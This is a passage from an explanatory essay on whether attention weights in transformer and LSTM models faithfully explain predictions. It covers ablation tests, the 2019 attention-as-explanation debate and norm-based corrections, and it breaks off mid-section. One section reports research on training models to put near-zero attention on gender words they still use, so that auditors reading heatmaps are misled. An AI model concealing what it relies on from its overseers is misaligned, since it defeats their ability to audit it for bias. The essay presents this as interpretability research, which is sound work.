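# Attention weights as explanations in transformer language models: dispersed attention and the selection of heads

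## What attention weights are and how an explanation is tested

A transformer is the neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Its attention component lets the computation at one position draw on the tokens before it. For each of those tokens, it computes a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight. These weights can look like an explanation of the model's output, an idea that goes back to the paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*. In it, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) suggested that attention might, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable, and they printed examples of attention patterns that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence.

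Suppose a model reads a long report and answers a question about it, and someone wants to know which sentences the answer came from. They want an attribution, which gives each source a score for how much it influenced the output. A source can be a token, a sentence, a passage or a whole document. The model has already computed attention weights while producing its answer, and these could serve as the scores. Finding out whether they make a good attribution requires a precise account of what the weights are and a test that doesn't itself depend on attention.

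### How a head computes its weights

Every token in the model has a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of the experiments). The vector starts as an embedding that depends only on the token, and each layer in turn adds something to it. At any depth, the vector is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, a running total that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. A layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. The attention part consists of many attention heads running in parallel.

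Take one head, and write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector of token $i$. The head multiplies this vector by three matrices whose entries come from training:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value vector. To update token $i$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$. The result is the attention logit:

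$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Tokens after $i$ get a logit of minus infinity, so the model can't look ahead. A function called softmax then turns the logits into attention weights, and the head uses the weights to mix the value vectors:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{z_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

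The output goes into the residual stream of token $i$ by plain addition. (Real models also have a normalization step and some way of encoding position, neither of which matters for what follows.)

Dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes the attention weights less concentrated on a few tokens. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 128$, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a typical dot product is about 11 in size, and softmax over values that large puts almost all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would make the gradients too small for training to work well, so they added the division.

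Suppose the text so far is "The parcel weighs nine", which is four tokens, and the model is about to predict "kilos". Suppose also that one head, working at "nine", has the logits 1, 3, 2 and 0 for the four tokens in order. The exponentials are 2.72, 20.09, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 31.19. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03, so "parcel" gets 64% of this head's attention. Because each weight is a share of the total, it also depends on the other tokens' logits. If the logit of "weighs" rises from 2 to 3, the weight on "parcel" falls to 0.46, although the logit of "parcel" has not changed.

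In the original description of the transformer, a layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix $W_O$ and letting it add to the residual stream independently of the others, which makes it sensible to talk about a single head's contribution. They also point out that a head performs two separable operations. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine which tokens the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information moves and how the head writes it, so someone who looks only at attention weights misses the second operation.

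### From many weights to one score per source

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Within a layer, groups of four heads share keys and values to save memory, but each head has its own queries and therefore its own attention weights. If a source sentence has 30 tokens and the answer has 20, there are 1,024 × 30 × 20 = 614,400 attention weights between them, which an attribution must reduce to one number.

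The simplest way to get it is average attention. Write $a_{\ell h}(i, j)$ for the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to input token $i$ while the model generates output token $j$. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and an output $Y$ of $|Y|$ tokens, the score of a source $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{L H |Y|} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{|Y|} \sum_{i \in s} a_{\ell h}(i, j)$$

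A source's score is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens, averaged over output tokens, heads and layers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses this score as a baseline for a method that learns a separate coefficient for each head.

Two papers that both report "average attention" may not be testing quite the same thing, because one may sum the weights over the tokens of each source while the other averages them. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the baseline as an average over the source's tokens. A sum can rank a sentence of 60 tokens above one of 6 simply because it is longer. An average gives a long passage with one decisive phrase a low score because the rest of the passage dilutes it. The choice between summing and averaging over the output tokens does not affect the ranking of sources, because it multiplies every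 score by the same factor.

Because the formula uses softmax weights, which always sum to 1 for one head at one position, the scores of all the sources, plus the weight on the question, the formatting tokens and the answer so far, also sum to 1. This would be true even if the model ignored the document and answered from memory. In that case, the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token (such as the first one) that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

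How well the crude average of attention weights works depends on the model. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a method that removes sentences from the context and records how the answer changes. Average attention came close to that method on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. A user can't tell from the formula which result to expect.

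### Influence and support

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished two meanings of saying that an answer comes from a source, because two research communities were using the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques. A corroborative attribution names sources that support the output, as a citation does, even if the model never saw them. For example, a statute can corroborate a legal draft that a model wrote without it. A contributive attribution names sources that caused the model to produce the output. Worledge and colleagues mostly had training documents in mind for this second kind, and the *ContextCite* paper later applied the distinction to text in the prompt.

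The contributive and corroborative answers can differ widely, as one of the failures that Cohen-Wang and colleagues report in that paper shows. They asked Phi-3-mini to summarize a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, after inserting a string of characters meant to make the model refuse. The model refused, but their method traced the refusal mainly to an ordinary sentence in the article, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire outside the United Nations. The model also refused when the string was removed. That sentence is the right answer in the contributive sense, but there is no right answer in the corroborative sense, because nothing in the article supports the statement "I cannot assist with that".

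A passage can also support a model's answer without influencing it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage that supports the answer by correctly stating that `df.append()` works in version 1 of the Python library pandas. If the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage changes nothing, so a method that measures influence gives it a score near zero. To see how much this matters, they compared the rankings that four attribution methods produced on a base model and on a version fine-tuned on relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical.

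Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, since a supporting passage should keep its score regardless of what the model has memorized. That seems right if the goal is to check an answer, but if the goal is to learn what the model relied on, the low score is correct because the passage made no difference. Faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution matches what the model relied on, belongs to the contributive reading. The usual claim for attention weights does too, since a weight is part of the computation and doesn't measure whether a sentence is evidence for anything.

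### Measuring influence by removing text

If a source influenced the output, removing it should make that output less likely. Ablation tests this by removing or masking a source (or, in other experiments, a head) and measuring how the output changes. This gives a reference point independent of attention. Ablation is slow, however, because removing sources one at a time takes one run of the model per source, and the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of the question-answering datasets in the *ContextCite* experiments, average 166 sentences and go up to 872. Attention weights would save much of this computation if they predicted the same effects.

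Two measures check whether they do. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid \text{full input}) - \log p(Y \mid \text{input without the top } k \text{ sources})$$

The experimenter recomputes the probability of the original response $Y$ instead of having the model generate a new one. A larger drop in probability means that the method found sources that mattered more.

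The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, not just the highest. The experimenter draws random ablations, each of which keeps some subset of the sources, and adds up the scores of the sources kept to predict how probable the response will be. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. It is 1 if the predictions put the ablations in exactly the right order, about 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they tend to reverse the order. Because only the order counts, attention scores don't have to be in units of probability to do well.

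An invented example illustrates both measures. A model reads three sources from a museum's website: (1) a sentence saying that the museum closes at nine on Fridays, (2) a sentence saying that it stays open late toward the weekend, and (3) the page title. When asked for Friday's closing time, the model answers "nine" with probability 0.80. Attribution A gives the three sources scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Attribution B, which is based on average attention, gives them 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, so it ranks the title first.

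For the top-1 drop, A removes source 1. The probability of the answer falls to 0.20, and the drop is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. B removes the title, the probability only falls to 0.78, and the drop is 0.03. For the LDS, take five ablations:

| Sources left in | Actual probability | Sum of scores, A | Sum of scores, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
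| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A puts the five rows in the right order, so its LDS is 1. B ranks them 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, where the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The squared differences in rank add up to 22, so the Spearman formula gives B an LDS of 1 − (6 × 22)/(5 × 24) = −0.10, and its scores are essentially uninformative about the effect of removing text.

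The top-$k$ drop gets less informative as $k$ approaches the number of sources. With $k = 2$, B removes the title and source 1; if source 2 alone leaves the answer at 0.18, B's drop is 1.49, compared with 2.59 for A. With $k = 3$, every method removes all the sources, so they all tie. Redundancy is also a problem for tests that remove one source at a time. If another sentence on the page also gave the closing time, removing either one alone would barely affect the answer, so both would appear unimportant. The LDS handles redundancy better because some of its random subsets leave out both sentences.

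Many studies evaluate methods with precision and recall instead of ablation. Precision is the fraction of a method's selected sources that are in a reference set, and recall is the fraction of the reference set that the method selects. If an experimenter plants five malicious passages in a context, and a method picks five passages of which four are malicious, precision and recall are both 0.8. The two are always equal when the method picks as many sources as the reference set contains. Wang and colleagues use this test for tracing attacks. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several documents, their attention-based method scored 0.95 on both measures in finding injected instructions, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, an earlier ablation-based method.

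Such numbers are stronger or weaker evidence of influence depending on where the reference set comes from. When someone plants an instruction to write a glowing review, and the model writes one that it wouldn't have written otherwise, there is little doubt that the instruction caused it. Human annotations are weaker evidence because they mark the sentences that support an answer, and the model may have used only one of those sentences, or none. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that in its own evaluation, agreement with reference sentences doesn't confirm that the selected sentences influenced the model's output, so it adds separate tests that change the input.

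### Inputs the model never saw

Ablation can also mislead, because a text with pieces removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Any change in the model's output may then be due more to the unusual input than to the missing information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the most careful argument for why this matters. They argue that training never taught the model how to respond to an input with those words removed, so its response depends heavily on accidents such as its random initialization. The explanation therefore partly reflects chance, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase et al. reject the common complaint that the cause of the drop becomes unclear, because for a given trained model, removing the words clearly caused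 the output to change.

They measured the problem on BERT and RoBERTa, two older transformers, which they trained to classify short texts. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Hiding tokens with an attention mask, or replacing them with a special mask token, reduced accuracy the least. Deleting them lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more on a sentiment task, and replacing their embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's by up to 10.45 points more.

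They propose training the model on ablated texts as well. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on ablated inputs and almost erased the differences between ways of removing tokens, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average. One of their measures, closely related to the top-$k$ drop, is how much confidence the model loses when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. With this training, the loss shrank by as much as 24 points for explanations found by a simple random search, so a fair part of their apparent success had come from the model's reaction to unusual inputs.

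Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. Its scores must predict the effects of interventions (agreement), and the model's training must have prepared it for that kind of intervention (validity). Their 8-billion-parameter model learns by filling in masked tokens, so its training prepares it for interventions that mask a token. Most language models, including Llama, learn by predicting the next token of intact text, which doesn't guarantee that masking is a valid intervention for them.

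It is hard to say how much this undermines the tests on current models, but it probably depends on the size of the pieces removed. In the *ContextCite* experiments, an ablation deletes whole sentences and joins up the rest. An article missing a few sentences still resembles ordinary writing, and a model trained on web-scale data has seen plenty of choppy prose. The 2025 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues learns from harsher ablations, in which an attention mask hides each token of the context with probability one half, leaving text unlike anything people write. The learned coefficients do carry over to whole sentences, which is somewhat reassuring.

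Even a natural-looking edit needs a baseline for comparison. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. As a control, they paraphrased a sentence instead, and the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance, though without the control the first rate would have looked like evidence of bias. Models react to almost any change in a prompt, including the removal of a source, so a top-$k$ drop means little until it is compared with the drop from removing the same amount of text at random.

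## The first tests of attention as explanation, in text classifiers

Translation systems used attention in 2014, before the transformer existed. Within a few years, researchers were adding attention layers to text classifiers and displaying the weights as a heatmap, a copy of the input with the most attended words shaded darkest. In 2019, several groups tested whether the predictions really depended on the shaded words. Most of the models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word while updating a running state, and most had a single attention layer that gave each word one weight.

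The typical model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction. It produces a vector $h_t$ for each word, called a hidden state, which can contain information from any other word in the text. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the weighted average into a prediction. With two classes, the probability of one of them is

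$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $\theta$ holds the final layer's parameters, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $s_t$ is the score that hidden state $t$ would produce alone. Because everything the model extracts from the text passes through this one average, the model seems like a favorable case for reading the attention weights as an explanation.

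### Comparing attention with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They trained models on seven two-way classification tasks (such as the sentiment of film reviews and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries), four question-answering tasks, and one task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when only that word is removed.

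"Attention is not Explanation" measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the fraction of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. On the IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The average τ was 0.20 for questions about CNN articles and only about 0.1 for telling baseball posts from hockey posts. The leave-one-out correlations were similar or a little lower on most tasks.

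Attention weights correlated more strongly with gradients in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The correlation rose to about 0.65 on IMDB and from 0.42 to 0.81 on one of the hospital tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network had weakened the correlation, because it computes attention over hidden states that any word may have influenced, while the heatmap displays the weights as if they belonged to the original words.

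Jain and Wallace conceded that long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, and that these might lower τ. But they pointed out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by 0.2 or more on average. They also conceded that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words, which are what someone reading a heatmap mostly cares about, and their experiment doesn't settle whether it does.

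### Different weights, same prediction

Their better-known experiments changed the attention weights of a trained model and nothing else. First they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had held most of the weight. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006.

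Then they searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two sets of weights have no words in common. The adversarial weights often came close to this maximum. For the review above, they highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that the original heatmap was misleading, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. Positive cases in the diabetes task were an exception, probably because a few words identify the disease almost by themselves.

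The formula for $p$ shows why such weights are easy to find. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted average of about −4.6. Suppose a text has four words with scores −6, −5, −4 and −3. The weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give −4.6, but so do 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which ignore the word that had the largest weight. An IMDB review has 179 words on average, so far more sets of weights give the same average. In the extreme case, the recurrent network has spread its prediction over the whole text, so that every $s_t$ is about −4.6, and every set of weights gives about the same probability.

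When the scores differ, the original weights still give some information about how this model arrived at −4.6, even though other weights could have produced the same output. When the scores are all alike, the weights make no difference to the output, and a heatmap of them explains nothing. Telling which case applies requires a removal test, because finding alternative weights doesn't distinguish them.

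### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently tested attention as an explanation at about the same time. They set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Their data were questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, sorted into five or ten ratings. Some of their models attended to words directly. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. Serrano and Smith altered only the last attention layer and asked only about the importance of the hidden states it received, which is a less demanding test than explaining the prediction by the original words.

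In the hierarchical recurrent models, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision for about 9 to 14% of documents. Removing a random sentence changed it much less often, so the weights carry some information. But for 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Redundancy partly explains why the decision so often stayed the same.

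Serrano and Smith therefore removed attention weights cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downward, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually did better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight did better still. In each of the 16 models with an encoder (a component that mixes in context before the attention layer), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In several models, the decision did not change until nearly all the weights had been removed.

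The comparison somewhat favors gradients. A gradient has a sign, so it separates items that support the decision from items that oppose it. An attention weight is always positive, so it cannot. Removing a highly attended sentence that argues for a different rating can therefore strengthen the original decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledged a version of this problem when they wrote that attention might mark what is influential for any class, not just the winning one. If so, attention could still be a fair measure of influence in general, but a poor guide to why the model chose this class.

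The encoder also mattered a lot here. Decisions changed after fewer removals with an encoder that mixes in only a word's immediate neighbors than with a recurrent one. With no encoder, they changed after far fewer removals still, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This matches what Jain and Wallace found with their simpler model, though they used a quite different method.

### Alternatives that a trained model would produce

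In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing but objected to their alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and picked new ones separately for each text. Because no model had produced these new weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter questioned whether they were a rival explanation.

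Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-way classification tasks with LSTM models. In one, they trained the model with uniform weights to see whether the task needs attention at all. Attention hardly mattered on the two news tasks, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks, since we can't learn whether attention is an explanation by shuffling weights that the model doesn't need. In another test, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights were quite stable for sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) but varied a lot for negative cases in the diabetes task, which makes the adversarial weights there less impressive.

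The next test used frozen attention weights from a trained LSTM in a simpler network, an MLP that sees each word without context. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't improve the MLP's predictions.

Finally, they trained adversaries as whole models. The training objective rewarded a new LSTM for matching the original's predictions with different attention weights, and one set of parameters had to do this for every text. They also used the adversaries' attention weights in the MLP. The table gives F1 scores.

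| Task | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, uniform weights | MLP, uniform weights | MLP, LSTM's weights | MLP, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped the MLP on all four tasks and worked better than weights the MLP learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than uniform ones on SST and IMDB. So ordinary training finds words that matter for the task. But this isn't evidence that the weights are faithful to the LSTM, because the MLP is a different model. The LSTM also processed the whole text before assigning its weights, so the weights may pass some of its prediction on to the MLP.

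Training did produce adversaries, though they were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. On IMDB, one reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's. On the diabetes dataset, a divergence of about 0.4 did not lower the score, but a divergence of 0.646 lowered it to 0.690.

Jain and Wallace's finding that other weights would give the same output for a text doesn't show that the model's own weights are a wrong explanation, because the model would never produce those other weights. Their search also exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, and the news tasks no longer count as evidence. Their correlation results still hold, and so does a more modest conclusion that Wiegreffe and Pinter accept. If an equally accurate model can attend to other words, a heatmap alone doesn't justify saying that the model called a review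 negative because it attended to "waste".

I would put less weight on the trained adversaries than either side does, for a reason based on Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) survey, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

They point out that comparing models in this way assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful, because one classifier may rely on harsh adjectives and another on a phrase like "two stars", and the two will still agree on most reviews. Their heatmaps should then differ, and each may accurately describe its own model. Removing words or weights within a single model avoids this problem, so the leave-one-out correlations and Serrano and Smith's removals are the stronger evidence against attention as explanation.

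### Plausible, faithful, and one of several

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people had been using "explanation" in two senses. The first requires an explanation to be faithful, while the second only requires it to be plausible, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as convincing to people. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a judge may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with none. Jacovi and Goldberg add that human judgments can't measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

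*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) shows that shuffling a model's attention weights can make its heatmaps far less plausible to people while only slightly reducing its accuracy. Annotators judged whether the three most attended words in an IMDB review were relevant to the model's prediction. They found the words relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights, but in only 12% with shuffled weights. Shuffling reduced the share of reviews the model classified correctly from 91% to 84%.

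If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other heatmaps is no objection, since people accept that an event can have several good explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this point by distinguishing "an" explanation from "the" explanation. It partly applies to faithfulness too. If a review contains both "boring" and "waste", and either alone would have led to the same prediction, naming only one is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace had already argued that a model should highlight both in such cases. But a faithful heatmap must still highlight words that influenced the prediction, and the existence of alternative weights can't show whether it does.

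### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that someone could deliberately train a model to put little attention on words it still uses. They trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a useful clue. They added the penalty $-\lambda \log(1 - m)$ to the usual training loss, where $m$ is the total attention on words such as "she" and "Mr.". The penalty grows as $m$ approaches 1, so the model learns to keep attention off these words.

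Penalizing attention to gender words during training barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy. In BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the head most attentive to these words originally gave them 99.7% of its weight. After training with the penalty, no head gave them more than a negligible share, and accuracy went from 97.2% to 97.1%. Without the gender words, accuracy was 95.0%, so the model was evidently still using them. The recurrent models still used the gender words by copying their information into the hidden states of neighboring words. A model without recurrent connections made the vectors of the gender words larger, so they still had an effect when multiplied by a tiny weight.

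Three graduate students then looked at heatmaps from the recurrent models. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. The sample is small, but the result is hardly surprising given what the heatmaps showed. An auditor can't rule out bias in a model by finding low attention on gender words. The result doesn't show that ordinary training causes the same concealment, since these models were explicitly trained to produce it.

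### Using gradients instead

By 2020, some researchers thought the debate had focused on the wrong method. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observed that most of these papers were meant to show a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Input saliency methods exist for this purpose. They include gradients, deletion of words, and passing the output score backward through the network layer by layer. All of them follow the computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Researchers were even grading attention by how well it matched gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly.

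Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output would respond to a change in a word's vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates saliency, which is how much the word contributed to the output. If the output is $3x$ and $x$ is 0, the gradient is 3 but the contribution is 0. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input, because the gradient at the input can be close to zero even for an important word.

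They don't claim that saliency methods are reliable in general. Deleting words creates unusual inputs, some saliency methods give unintuitive results, and a list of scores per word can't express how words interact. For the stated purpose, though, their argument seems right about the classifiers of the time, and a mathematical analysis in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also supported it. Their answer to the objection that attention takes less computation is weaker for language models. They called the one extra backward pass needed for a gradient extremely efficient, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that for a language model it requires significant additional computation and memory. Attention therefore has a practical advantage if someone can make it accurate enough.

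### From one attention layer to many heads

Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer lowered performance substantially, even for classifying single texts, so the finding that shuffled weights barely matter doesn't carry over to transformers. The type of task matters too. In a recurrent classifier of single texts, the query is the same for every input, so attention does little more than filter words. When the model also has a question or a half-finished translation to work from, the weights depend on that as well. Training with uniform weights reduced accuracy on IMDB by less than one point but lowered a translation system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.3 to 20.9. A language model answering a question about a document is much closer to the translation system than to the single-text classifier.

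The trained adversaries may not carry over either. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to produce them for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that their own method, counting changed decisions, makes little sense for a model that chooses among many thousands of next tokens, because almost any disturbance can change the choice.

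The argument from alternative weights, on the other hand, has a mathematical version for transformers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights. Suppose that a head reads $n$ tokens, and add a small change $\delta_j$ to each weight. The output stays the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

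where the second condition keeps the weights summing to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, a value vector has 128 entries, so these are 129 equations in $n$ unknowns. With 1,000 tokens, at least 871 independent directions of change leave the head's output exactly as it was. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions also keeps them positive. There are then infinitely many sets of weights with the same output.

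This result is weaker evidence against attention than it sounds, because the proof only guarantees small changes to the weights, and there may be little room to change them if nearly all the weight sits on one token. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because a head computes its weights from queries and keys and can't produce every possible set of weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore uses a stricter definition that only counts alternatives the head could compute. Still, part of the attention pattern can be irrelevant to the output. When Brunner and colleagues subtracted that part in BERT, a large peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared, and the remaining weights resembled the original ones less as texts got longer.

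The mixing of context that made attention a weaker explanation in recurrent classifiers also occurs in every layer of a transformer. More attention doesn't reliably mean more influence in language models either. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention on function words by 16 to 24% in several models without a consistent gain in performance.

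Transformers add a choice among heads. The recurrent classifiers had one set of attention weights at their last layer, which either worked as an explanation or didn't, while a transformer with 1,024 heads may have some that track influence well and many that don't. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, since every explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always be found. They wanted measures of how faithful a method is for a given model, task or input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers can still only assess faithfulness through proxies, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

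## What an attention weight leaves out

A head's output is a sum of vectors, and the attention weight is only one factor in each term. Multiplying each value vector by $W_O$ before adding them up gives the same result as multiplying the total afterward, so the head's output is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$$

The transformed value vector $f(x_j)$ is what the head would write into the residual stream if it gave token $j$ all its attention.

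Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, a comma and the word "refund", and that vectors have just two entries.

| Token | Weight | Transformed value vector | Its length | Weight × vector | Length of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| "refund" | 0.2 | (4, −3) | 5 | (0.80, −0.60) | 1.0 |

The output is the sum of the two products, (1.04, −0.28). It points in nearly the same direction as the vector for "refund", although the comma had four times the weight.

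### Length and direction

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing the weight with the length of the product, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. They call this a norm-based analysis, after the mathematical term for a vector's length. In BERT, the lengths of the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. For the separator token that marks the end of a passage in BERT's input, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. Larger weights therefore tended to multiply shorter vectors, as also happens at attention sinks in newer models. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, but attention weights hardly varied with word frequency.

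Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction on a German-to-English translation system. For each English word, they checked the German word with the largest weight, and the one with the largest product, against a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with products. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. A reference alignment records which words translate each other, so these results are better evidence that the corrected scores are plausible than that they are faithful.

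Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ran a more direct test on four current models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. They also took direction into account, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Their score measures how much of the output $o_i$ comes from each token:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

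The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the example, the comma gets a score of 0.14 and "refund" gets 0.86. Scores always sum to 1, but a token whose vector points away from the output gets a negative score.

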